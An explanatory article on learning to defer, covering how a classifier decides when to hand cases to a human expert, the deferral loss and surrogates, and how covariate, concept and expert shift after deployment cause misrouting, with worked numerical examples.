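# Learning to defer when deployment data differ from training data

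## How a system learns when to hand a case to an expert

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a model and a person. For each case, the system either answers or hands the case to an expert, and it learns from past data which to do. It is usually considered for jobs such as reading medical images, moderating online posts and checking payments for fraud, where a model can process every case but people have time for only some of them. The past data come from particular cases and experts. After launch, the cases, the experts or the correct answers can change, and the system may then choose wrongly between answering a case and handing it over.

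*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays alongside a radiologist. The classifier predicts a label from the image, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. The deferral rule, which many papers call the rejector or the router, decides whether to use that prediction or send the scan to the radiologist. The radiologist is the expert, whose reading of a deferred scan is final.

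Suppose 1,000 scans arrive. The classifier answers 700 of them and gets 665 right, and the radiologist reads the other 300 and gets 255 right. The deferral rate is 30%, and coverage, the share the classifier keeps, is 70%. Kept-case accuracy is 665 out of 700, or 95%. System accuracy, which counts both the classifier's and the radiologist's answers, is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. Deferring every difficult scan will raise kept-case accuracy, but it will lower system accuracy if the radiologist does worse on those scans than the classifier would have done.

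To learn when to defer, the system needs the image, the correct label and the radiologist's own reading for each training scan. The label and the reading are separate even when both come from radiologists. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the reading could come from a single radiologist who took no part in that consensus. The radiologist may also have information the classifier lacks, such as the patient's medical history, and so can sometimes be more accurate than even the best classifier that uses only the image.

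### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Write x for the scan, y for the correct label and m for the radiologist's reading. Let h(x) be the classifier's prediction, and let r(x) be 1 if the rule defers the scan and 0 if it keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the combined 0-1 loss as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

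Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the distribution that produced the training data. A kept scan counts as an error if the classifier is wrong, and a deferred scan counts as one if the radiologist is wrong, so the loss is one minus system accuracy. If consulting the radiologist has a cost c(x), the second term includes it as well.

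Because the loss is an average over scans, the best rule is the one that minimises the expected error on each scan separately. Take one scan x. If the system keeps it, the best it can do is predict the most probable label. Call that label's probability a(x); the expected error is 1 − a(x). If the system defers, the expected error is 1 − e(x), where e(x) is the probability that the radiologist is right on a scan like this one, and the cost c(x) comes on top. Deferring is at least as good when

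1 − e(x) + c(x) ≤ 1 − a(x), which is the same as e(x) − c(x) ≥ a(x).

The optimal rule defers when the expert's chance of being right, minus the consultation cost, is at least the probability of the most likely label. Two invented scans illustrate the rule when consultation is free.

| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability, a(x) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Radiologist's chance of being right, e(x) | 0.97 | 0.55 |
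| Expected error if kept | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Expected error if deferred | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Optimal choice | defer | keep |

The rule sends the expert the scan on which the classifier's confidence is very high and leaves the classifier the scan on which its confidence is near chance. The expected error averages 0.215 across the two scans. Deferring whenever the classifier's confidence fell below 0.80 would reverse both choices and raise the average to 0.265. Such confidence thresholds are simpler to build, however, and remain a serious alternative.

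Adding a penalty c for each consultation can change which cases the system defers. If c = 0.10, one consultation is as bad as a tenth of an error, and the radiologist's 0.97 on scan A counts as 0.87. That is below the system's 0.92, so the system keeps both scans. If the radiologist's time is the constraint, a designer can cap the deferral rate instead of setting a penalty.

A real system has only estimates of the true values of a(x) and e(x). Most of the problems that can arise after launch are errors in those estimates.

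### From the reject option to learning to defer

Before the term "learning to defer" existed, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way for a pattern recognition system to refuse cases and how its error rate falls as it refuses more. In Chow's rule, each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, and the system refuses when its expected error reaches c. The optimal rule above reduces to Chow's when the expert is never wrong, since setting e(x) to 1 gives 1 − c ≥ a(x). Chow's model doesn't cover what happens to a refused case. In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri built refusal into training, as Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) recount in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, but they also gave it a constant penalty.

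In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the reject option's constant loss with the loss that the next decision-maker incurs on each case. They called this learning to defer, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which that loss is the same for every case. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A model with a reject option would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

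Their training method was fragile. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and simulated an expert who recognises some classes perfectly and guesses on the rest. When the expert knew seven classes or fewer, the system almost never deferred. The classifier's measured loss fell towards zero during training while the expert's stayed the same, so keeping a case always seemed to give a lower loss than deferring. Training with a different loss function fixed the problem.

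### Why training needs a surrogate

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. The 0-1 loss provides no such direction because a small adjustment usually changes no decision. The error count stays the same until a decision flips, then jumps.

The problem remains hard even with simpler models. Mozannar and colleagues studied tasks with two labels where some pair of a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule makes no errors. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear pair even slightly better than coin-flipping, unless NP = RP (meaning that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check). The same task is easy without deferral. They also gave an exact integer-programming method that works for problems of moderate size.

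Most designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count of errors. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier. The classifier already has one output score for each label, and they add one more for "defer". A softmax function turns all the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Write s(k | x) for the share of label k and s(defer | x) for the share of the extra output. The loss on one training case is

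−log s(y | x) − 1{m = y} · log s(defer | x)

The first term rewards a large share on the correct label, as in ordinary classifier training. The second rewards a large share on "defer", but only on cases the expert got right. When the expert was wrong, the second term is zero, so training moves share away from "defer" and towards the correct label. When the expert was right, both terms apply, but the shares have a fixed total, so a larger share for one option leaves less for the other. In use, the system predicts the label with the largest share, unless "defer" has the largest share, in which case the expert gets the case.

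A short calculation shows why this recovers the optimal rule. Over many cases with the same x, the first term for label k appears with weight p(k | x), the probability that k is correct, and the second term appears with weight e(x). The weights add up to 1 + e(x), and the average loss is lowest when each share is proportional to its weight:

s(k | x) = p(k | x) / (1 + e(x)) and s(defer | x) = e(x) / (1 + e(x))

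The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest share when e(x) exceeds a(x). For scan A, the ideal shares are about 0.47 for the likelier label, 0.04 for the other label and 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. For scan B, they are about 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35, so the system classifies the scan itself.

On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag's classifier alone was right 90.5% of the time. A simulated expert who knows five of the ten classes and guesses on the others is right about 55% of the time. The combined system, trained on the surrogate loss, reached 93.4%. So an expert much less accurate than the classifier can still improve the system, provided the expert is strong on some cases and the deferral rule can find them. The simulation makes them easy to find because the expert's skill depends only on the class.

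The shares work well for choosing between classifier and expert, but less well as probabilities. By the formula above, s(defer | x) divided by 1 − s(defer | x) should equal e(x), which cannot exceed 1. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, computed this ratio on CIFAR-10 with another simulated expert and found that it exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. This can happen because the softmax allows the share of "defer" to rise above one half. Their alternative gives every output its own yes-or-no loss, so the estimate of e(x) always lies between 0 and 1. Its average calibration error was 3.0%, against 7.6% for the softmax version after they had capped the impossible values at 1. Anyone who wants to monitor an expert's estimated reliability over time, as well as route cases, has reason to prefer the alternative.

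### What consistency promises

Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the current definition of consistency: whenever a sequence of models brings the surrogate loss towards its lowest possible value, their decisions also bring the deferral loss towards its own.

The proof assumes that the scores can be any function of the input. Real models are more limited, so the guarantee may not hold for them. Mozannar and colleagues built a synthetic problem that a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can solve without error. Every earlier method they tried on it, including those using consistent surrogates, failed to find a good pair.

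The consistency guarantee also assumes unlimited data. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this matters when consulting the expert has a fixed cost. The cost adds a term to the surrogate that spreads share over all the labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are 100 labels, the cost is 0.1, and the expert is sure to be wrong on a given case. If the correct label has probability 0.90 and its nearest rival 0.05, their ideal shares are about 0.09 and 0.01. The order is still right, as consistency requires, but a model trained on a finite sample can easily swap two labels whose shares are so close. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the classifier's accuracy on its own training data dropped markedly as the cost rose.

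Adding experts shrinks the gap between labels in a similar way, even when consultation is free. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with several experts the denominator becomes 1 plus the sum of their probabilities of being right. Ten experts who are each right 80% of the time would shrink the gap between the two labels of scan B from 0.20 to about 0.02. In one of the paper's experiments, adding simulated specialists in dog breeds to a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lowered system accuracy even though the pool had become strictly more capable. The paper's own surrogate counts only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on each training case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead estimates the label probabilities and each expert's reliability separately, so that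 they no longer share a total.

The E in the loss is an average over the distribution of the training data, which covers the scans, their labels and the radiologist's readings. Consistency applies only to that distribution, and this is the most important condition for a system in use. Even a perfectly trained system has no guarantee at a hospital whose patients, diseases or radiologists differ from those in the training set.

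### One-stage and two-stage training

One-stage, or joint, training fits the classifier and the deferral rule together on a single loss, as the softmax surrogate does. Two-stage, or post-hoc, training fixes the classifier first and then fits the deferral rule around it. (Madras and colleagues also call their framework two-stage, but they mean the order of the decisions: first the model, then the person.)

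Joint training lets a small model use its limited capacity where the expert is weak. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups, with an expert who is perfect on the larger one and a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary. The classifier will probably separate neither group properly if it is fitted to everybody, but if training takes the expert into account, it can ignore the larger group and do well on the smaller. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training with a modified surrogate beat separately trained models by 6.4 percentage points on average. The modification drops the surrogate's first term on every case the expert gets right, which gives up consistency. The consistent version only matched the separately trained models.

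*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much more error two-stage training can produce than joint training. The bounds depend on the flexibility of the classifier's and deferral rule's model families, measured by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. Let d be the VC dimension of the classifier's family and k that of the rule's. With two labels and unlimited data, the worst-case gap in error is at least 1/(d + 1) and at most k/d, for the best choice of families of those sizes. For d = 100 and k = 10, the gap is between about 1 and 10 percentage points. It closes as the classifier's family becomes more flexible relative to the rule's, which suggests that a large modern network can often be trained as the classifier without taking the expert into account. The system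 may still need the expert, who can have information unavailable to any classifier.

With limited data, either joint or two-stage training can perform better. Joint training in its plain form needs an expert's reading for every training case. Two-stage training can fit the classifier on all the labelled cases and use the scarcer expert readings only for the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues derive a better error bound for two-stage training when cases without expert readings are plentiful and the model family contains the best possible classifier. Mozannar and Sontag found that joint training did better when every case had a reading but cases were few. With 2,000 training images, their single network reached 70.1% system accuracy, against 62.3% for a method that trains one network for the label and another for the expert's reliability. The two methods performed about equally on a set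 of tweets that might contain hate speech.

Leitão and colleagues argue that a jointly trained classifier that has specialised away from the deferred cases is of little use on them, so it cannot advise the expert there. If the fraud analysts in their example become unavailable, the classifier must handle those cases anyway. A two-stage system avoids this problem because its classifier is fitted to all the cases. It is also easier to change. In one of the methods of Narasimhan and colleagues, the designer estimates the label probabilities and the expert's error rate once, and can then alter the consultation cost without retraining.

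### Covariate, concept and expert shift

Both kinds of training rely on cases after launch resembling those before it. Three parts of the problem can change, separately or together.

- Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the relation between input and correct label stays the same, as when a hospital begins to scan many more children.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct label, as when fraudsters learn to imitate the purchases of honest customers.
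- Expert shift is a change in the expert's reliability, or of the expert, while the correct labels stay as they were; Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the example of a radiologist who tires in the course of a working day.

Concept and expert shift can change the optimal decision for a given scan, whereas covariate shift mainly exposes the system to scans for which its estimates are poor. The estimated risk does not necessarily rise on those scans. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental monitoring, warns that a risk estimate fitted on familiar data can drift towards low risk on a new river, so the system would keep cases it has no basis for answering.

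No training method can rule this out in general. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee that holds under arbitrary change must either assume something about the change or allow the system to decline some cases. A system that can defer can decline cases, but the theory of declining counts only the errors on the cases the system keeps. In learning to defer, an expert must still answer the declined cases, and the benefit depends on how well the expert does on them.

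## Identifying what has changed since training

When a system loses accuracy after launch, the right repair depends on which side of the optimal deferral rule has gone wrong. The rule compares e(x) − c(x), the expert's chance of being right minus the consultation cost, with a(x), the probability of the most likely label. A real classifier does not always pick the most likely label, so in practice e(x) − c(x) is compared with the classifier's own chance of being right, which is at most a(x). A system misroutes a case when its estimates put these two quantities in the wrong order, and the mistake increases the expected loss by the difference between their true values. If a radiologist would be right on 80% of scans of some type and the classifier on 55%, each such scan that the system keeps adds 0.25 errors on average.

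### Covariate shift

Covariate shift changes how often each kind of case arrives. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists common causes in medical imaging: scanners from different manufacturers, different imaging protocols and changes in the patient population, for example when a new disease appears in a pandemic. The label probabilities for any given scan stay the same, and so does the expert's chance of being right, provided the expert works in the same way and with the same information. The optimal rule treats each scan separately, so it stays optimal when the mix of scans changes.

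A cap on the deferral rate is an exception, because deferring one scan can then leave no room to defer another. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that the best policy under a cap defers the cases with the largest expected saving. If many new scans arrive on which the expert is especially useful, they can therefore take the place of scans that the expert used to read, even though nothing about those scans has changed.

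A trained deferral rule can misroute cases under covariate shift even when the optimal rule has not changed. The simplest reason is missing training data. The surrogate loss is an average over training cases, so it does not constrain the scores for a kind of case that never appeared. Two networks can have the same training loss even if one defers every case in a new region and the other defers none. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) points out that the classifier and the deferral rule both have to extrapolate in such regions, which is unreliable without strong assumptions about the shape of the functions they estimate.

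Sparse data cause a similar problem. Suppose a type of scan makes up 1% of 2,000 training cases. With only 20 readings, an estimate that the radiologist is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the rule can easily assign these scans to the classifier even when the radiologist is 10 points more accurate. During validation, this mistake lowers system accuracy by 0.1 points, which is too little to notice. If the same type grows to 30% of cases after launch, the mistake lowers accuracy by 3 points.

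The remaining problem comes from models with limited flexibility, and more data would not fix it. If two groups of patients need different boundaries between "keep" and "defer" but the rule can draw only one straight line, training places the line to suit the larger group. If the other group later becomes the larger one, a different line would be better, even though the correct decision for each patient has not changed.

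### An example with three kinds of case

The following invented figures show how a new kind of case can lower accuracy without changing the deferral rate. Region C is absent from training, and the deferral rule treats its cases like those in region A.

| Region | Share in training | Share after launch | Classifier right | Expert right | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 95% | 90% | keep |
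| B | 20% | 20% | 70% | 88% | defer |
| C | 0% | 30% | 55% | 80% | keep |

In training, system accuracy is 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 88 = 93.6%, and the rule is optimal in both regions. After launch, system accuracy falls to 0.50 × 95 + 0.20 × 88 + 0.30 × 55 = 81.6%. The deferral rate is still 20%, and the expert is still right on 88% of the deferred cases, so a manager who watched only those two figures would see no change. Accuracy on the kept cases has fallen from 95% to 80%, but measuring this drop requires correct labels for cases that no person has read.

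Deferring region C would raise system accuracy to 89.1%, but would require a deferral rate of 50%. Of the 12 points lost, 7.5 therefore come from misrouting. The other 4.5 come from harder cases, and even ideal routing between this classifier and this expert could not recover them. If the expert had time for only 20% of cases, that time would be best spent on region C, where deferral raises accuracy on the deferred cases by 25 points, compared with 18 in region B. The classifier would then handle all of B and a third of C, and system accuracy would reach only 83.0%.

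The answer changes if the expert is also poor on region C. If the expert were 50% accurate there, deferring C would give 80.1% accuracy overall, 1.5 points worse than keeping it. The trained rule would then be right to keep C, but only by chance, and only a better classifier or a different expert could help. The break-even point is 55%, the classifier's own accuracy on C. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that sending a fixed set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model. On its river data, the formula put the break-even point at 93.05%, and simulated reviewers began to help when their accuracy was somewhere between 90% and 95%. The classifier was already accurate on those days, so even a good reviewer could lower accuracy.

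Failures like the one in region C do occur. In the same study, the classifier was wrong on 34–83% of days at ten river stations that were absent from training, but a confidence rule sent only 8–36% of days to review.

A standard correction for covariate shift is to reweight the training cases by the ratio of their frequency after launch to their frequency in training. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), a paper on choosing which data to collect, reports that reweighting has proved effective against the biases covariate shift can cause. In the example, each case from A would get a weight of 0.625 and each case from B a weight of 1. Region C has no training cases to reweight, so someone has to collect cases there.

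### How joint training can weaken the classifier

Covariate shift poses another risk when the classifier and deferral rule are trained jointly. The classifier may be weak on the kinds of cases that training left to the expert, and after the shift the rule may assign such cases to the classifier.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, deliberately built this trade-off into training. Their loss scores a weighted average of the human's answer and the model's, and the weight on the human's answer reflects the system's tendency to ask the human. When that weight is close to 1, the model's answer hardly affects the loss, so training improves the model on other cases. They tested the method on classifying galaxies, using real answers from volunteers, and on finding breast cancer metastases in tissue images, using real answers from pathologists. Joint training changed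 which errors the model made by putting more emphasis on cases that people find difficult. The benefit was greatest when the model had limited capacity, which is also when neglecting the other cases helps most.

How much accuracy the classifier gives up on deferred cases depends on the training loss. With Mozannar and Sontag's basic softmax surrogate, the ideal softmax outputs for the labels stay proportional to the label probabilities even on those cases, so a flexible classifier with unlimited data would lose no accuracy. Their modified version is riskier because, without the label term on cases the expert gets right, the classifier learns only from cases the expert gets wrong.

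Suppose a certain kind of scan is clear with probability 0.80 and shows pneumonia with probability 0.20. A radiologist who also has the patient's history might read 95% of the clear scans and 60% of the pneumonia scans correctly, which is 88% overall. Always predicting "clear" would be right only 80% of the time, so deferring is correct. The radiologist misreads 12% of the scans, made up of 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% that are clear and 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% that show pneumonia. A classifier that learns only from these misread scans will therefore favour pneumonia. If the system later has to classify such a scan itself, it will be right 20% of the time instead of 80%.

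Mozannar and colleagues proposed a surrogate with a milder form of the same weakness. Apart from a constant factor, its loss on one training case is

−log[ s(y | x) + 1{m = y} · s(defer | x) ]

When the expert is right, the loss treats probability on "defer" the same as probability on the correct label. Suppose the system puts 0.98 on "defer" and 0.01 on each of two labels. The loss is only about 0.01, although the classifier favors neither label. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have high error across a large part of the data. They therefore mix in an ordinary classification loss computed over the labels alone. In this example that loss would be 0.69, which would push the classifier to learn the correct label. The mixture loses the guarantee of finding an error-free classifier and deferral rule when the model families contain such a pair, so they tune the deferral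 threshold on validation data instead.

The theory so far concerns performance without shift. Charusaie and colleagues bound the gap in system error between joint and two-stage training on a single distribution, and their formulation assigns the classifier a dummy label on deferred cases because its answer there has no effect. In their experiment on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, the advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier, so a designer with a large network has good reason to avoid the risks of specialisation.

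Few studies have tested learned deferral under shift, and they do not isolate the errors a classifier makes in regions it neglected during training because it deferred those cases. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* simulated a choice between two actions whose relative merit depended on two features, then shifted the average of one feature between training and deployment. The learned policy did worse on its own as the shift grew, and a jointly trained system that also sent unusual cases to the simulated human did best. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested one-stage and two-stage systems on blurred and noisy images, and both performed poorly. These results are for whole systems, so they mix ordinary extrapolation errors with errors in the neglected regions. A direct test would make a jointly trained classifier answer the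 cases it used to defer and compare it with a classifier trained on all cases, before and after the shift.

### Concept shift

Concept shift changes a(x), and usually e(x) too, because the expert's reliability also depends on what the correct label is:

e(x) = Σ p(k | x) · P(m = k | y = k, x)

The sum over the labels k weights the expert's accuracy on each label by that label's probability. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate a type of purchase, and the share of these purchases that are honest falls from 98% to 80%. The purchases look the same as before, so the classifier gives the same answer with the same confidence. If the imitation also fools the analysts, a(x) and e(x) fall together. The routing may then still be correct, and the repair is to retrain the classifier or find new information that separates honest purchases from fraudulent ones.

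Checking the inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists changes in user behaviour, changes in measurement error and unrecorded factors among the causes of concept shift. It also appears to be common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues (not the Liu and colleagues who studied multiple experts) that found concept shift to be the main source of lost performance across a wide range of real examples.

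A change in how common a disease is can have the same effect on the deferral rule. For example, suppose a certain kind of scan is equally common among patients with and without pneumonia, so the probability of pneumonia given the scan equals the prevalence of pneumonia. If a radiologist who also has the patient's history recognises 95% of the pneumonia patients with such scans and clears 85% of the others, whether it is best to defer to the radiologist depends on the prevalence.

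| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability, a(x) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Radiologist's chance of being right, e(x) | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Optimal choice | keep | defer |

The image, the classifier and the radiologist's skill are the same in both columns. A rule trained at 10% prevalence would still keep these scans, causing an average of 0.18 errors per scan. A designer who has recorded the radiologist's accuracy separately for each label can recompute both quantities from the new prevalence without collecting more readings.

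*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a new scanner can alter a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease. A correction designed for scanners will fail if the cause is a change in prevalence, so the paper offers a method for distinguishing prevalence shift, covariate shift (a change in the images) and mixtures of the two.

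### Expert shift

Expert shift changes e(x) but not a(x). Mou and colleagues note that most learning-to-defer methods assume the expert's reliability is fixed. When it changes, the system continues to route cases using an outdated estimate. Reliability can change even if the expert's skill does not. For example, a radiologist who loses access to patients' histories will become less reliable on the same scans.

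In the earlier example, suppose the mix of cases stays as it was in training but the expert's accuracy on region B falls from 88% to 65%. The rule still defers B, and system accuracy falls from 93.6% to 89.0%. Keeping B would give 90.0%, so only 1 point of the 4.6-point loss comes from misrouting. Anyone who checks the expert's answers against correct labels can see that the expert's accuracy has fallen.

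An improvement in the expert's accuracy can be harder to detect. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time on region A, and the expert's accuracy there rises from 90% to 97%. The system should now start to defer cases from A, but the expert never reads them, so ordinary operation produces no evidence of the improvement.

### Finding the cause in data

Several shifts often happen at once, and the designer then needs to know how much each contributes. Cai and colleagues developed a method that splits a change in average loss into three parts. They first train an auxiliary classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs. Cases that it cannot place with confidence are common to both periods, and they get most of the weight in a "shared" population. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input, its weight in the shared population is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x)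 + q(x)). Write R_old(x) and R_new(x) for the average loss on input x before and after the change. The total change in loss is then the sum of

- E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old], the effect of a larger share of difficult but familiar cases
- E_shared[R_new − R_old], the effect of a changed relation between input and label
- E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new], the effect of cases that were rare or absent in training

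Their example is a model that predicts whether people are employed. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland has more people whose employment was already hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginia data may be enough. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of employment in the two states, the model needs new labels or additional inputs. If Maryland has groups that were rare in West Virginia, a survey can target those groups. The method needs some labelled cases from Maryland, but fewer than training a new model would.

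In the three-region example, the method attributes 0.3 of the 12 lost points to difficult familiar cases, none to a changed relation and 11.7 to new cases. This locates the problem in region C, but the calculation never uses the expert's accuracy there, so it can't show whether the classifier or the expert should answer those cases. A team that runs a deferral system should therefore analyze the classifier's errors and the expert's separately. To measure the expert's errors, the expert must also read some cases that the system would normally leave to the classifier.

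Averages can also hide a serious decline in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler split between changes in inputs and changes in outcomes, and looks for subgroups in which either has caused a large drop in performance. A domain expert sets the minimum group size and the minimum decline that matter. Once a team has found a concept shift, it can use the method in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* to look for the smallest set of features whose changed relation to the label explains the drop.

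All these comparisons need a sound baseline. Liu and colleagues describe how consultation costs and multiple experts can leave a jointly trained classifier underfitted from the start. A team that first measures the classifier's accuracy months after launch could mistake this underfitting for the effect of a shift. Before launch, the team should record the accuracy of both the classifier and the expert on the same held-out cases.

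| Kind of shift | Data needed to recognise it | Part of the system to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: familiar cases in new proportions | Inputs from before and after launch; labels and expert readings to measure the loss | The deferral rule, and the classifier if its flexibility is limited: refit on reweighted training data |
| Covariate shift: cases absent from training | Inputs to find the new cases; labels and expert readings on a sample of them | The deferral rule if the expert is better on these cases; otherwise the classifier or the choice of expert |
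| Concept shift: changed prevalence | Labels for a random sample of all new cases, including kept ones | The label probabilities and the estimate of the expert's reliability |
| Concept shift: other changes in the correct answer | New labels for cases that look familiar, both kept and deferred, with expert readings | The classifier and its inputs first, then the deferral rule |
| Expert shift | Recent expert readings with independent labels, including some cases the system would keep | The deferral rule's estimate of the expert's reliability |

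## Choosing how the deferral rule is built

How much work each repair takes depends on how the deferral rule is built. Besides joint training and a post-hoc rule, a builder can choose an uncertainty threshold, which defers whenever the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a set level and uses no information about the expert.

### Data, retraining and assumptions

Joint training needs expert readings, which can be expensive. In the fraud example of Leitão and colleagues, analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, so the company would have to pay for readings on the rest. The readings it already has are a biased sample, because analysts mostly see purchases that the model was unsure about. Filling in the missing readings with a statistical model of the analysts can fail because of the same bias. Readings are also missing after launch, because the system collects none on the cases it keeps. Leitão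 and colleagues conclude that operators cannot update a jointly trained system with the data it naturally produces.

Joint training also requires control over the classifier. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* that regulation or the manufacturer's intellectual property often prevents hospitals from modifying a diagnostic system they have bought.

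The builder can fit a post-hoc rule using expert readings on only a held-out sample, provided the sample includes cases the system would not defer. If the expert changes, the builder can refit the rule without changing the classifier. However, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines the second-stage training loss in terms of the first-stage classifier, so a new version of the classifier needs a new rule.

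Narasimhan and colleagues show how estimation errors affect the post-hoc rule described earlier. With a fixed consultation cost c, its expected loss exceeds the optimum by at most the sum of

- (1 + c) times the average error in the label probabilities, added up over the labels
- twice the average error in the expert's estimated error rate.

Both averages are over the cases the system receives, so estimates that were accurate during validation can give a much weaker guarantee once the mix of cases changes.

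An uncertainty threshold needs no expert readings. A team that only wants to defer 20% of cases can set the threshold from unlabelled scores and change the deferral rate later without retraining. The design assumes that the expert helps most where the classifier is least certain, and that a given score will mean the same thing after launch as before.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out when the first of those assumptions is harmless. They studied cascades, in which a small model answers the easy inputs and passes the others to a larger model that uses more compute. The larger model takes the expert's place.

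The classifier is right on case x with probability b(x), and the expert is right with probability e(x). The optimal rule defers the cases with the lowest b(x) − e(x), while a confidence threshold defers those with the lowest b(x). Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the two rules are equally accurate at every deferral rate if b(x) − e(x) and b(x) rank the cases in the same order.

An expert with the same error rate on every case meets this condition, since subtracting a constant does not change a ranking. An expert who struggles with the same cases as the classifier also meets it, provided the expert's accuracy falls more slowly than the classifier's.

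In the earlier example with three regions, both rankings put C at the bottom and A at the top, so a threshold on b(x) would defer the right cases even though C is new. If the expert were right on only 50% of region C, against the classifier's 55%, deferral would raise accuracy by 18 points on B and lower it by 5 on C, but the threshold would still defer C first. If the expert had time for 20% of cases, they would all come from region C, and system accuracy would be 77.0%, below the 78.0% the classifier would reach alone. Deferring region B instead would give 81.6%.

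The theorem is about the true b(x), but in practice a threshold uses the classifier's own confidence, which may stay high in region C even though the classifier is often wrong there.

### Three ways the threshold fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the condition breaks down or the confidence misleads.

The first model was a small network trained on all the ImageNet classes. The second was a larger specialist trained on every picture from 119 dog classes and a varying share of the other pictures. When the specialist had seen all the other pictures, the confidence threshold did about as well as a rule that used both models' confidence. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, the threshold did clearly worse, because it sent the specialist many pictures that weren't of dogs.

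In a test of label noise, the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes were given random labels, so neither model could learn those classes. The first model had low confidence on them, so the threshold wasted deferrals on images that the second model could not classify either.

To test distribution shift, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on data in which some classes had 500 images each and the rest had 50, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes. A learned rule deferred those images, and its advantage over the threshold became clearer as the number of rare classes grew. This is a change in prevalence, since every test class also appeared in training. They leave entirely unfamiliar inputs to future work.

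### Learning where the expert is better

The learned rules in these experiments were post-hoc. One assigns each held-out case a target of 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this target from the first model's output probabilities, and the system defers to the second model when the prediction exceeds the consultation cost.

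Such a rule helps only if the expert's errors can be predicted from the rule's inputs. Otherwise, its best estimate is the same expert accuracy for every case, which makes it equivalent to the confidence threshold. The rule can also overfit, even when it is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and the learned rule did well on its own training cases but failed to generalise.

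The ranking argument applies unchanged to people, because it uses only the expert's chance of being right on each case. A threshold can fail when the expert is a radiologist who specialises in children's scans, just as it did with the dog network. The training method is harder to transfer. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted their rules on 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and having a radiologist read that many images would be far more expensive than running a second network on them. Two of their three learned rules also use the second model's probabilities, whereas a person usually gives only an answer. A person may also know things that are not in the image, so the classifier's outputs may give no indication of which cases that person is good at.

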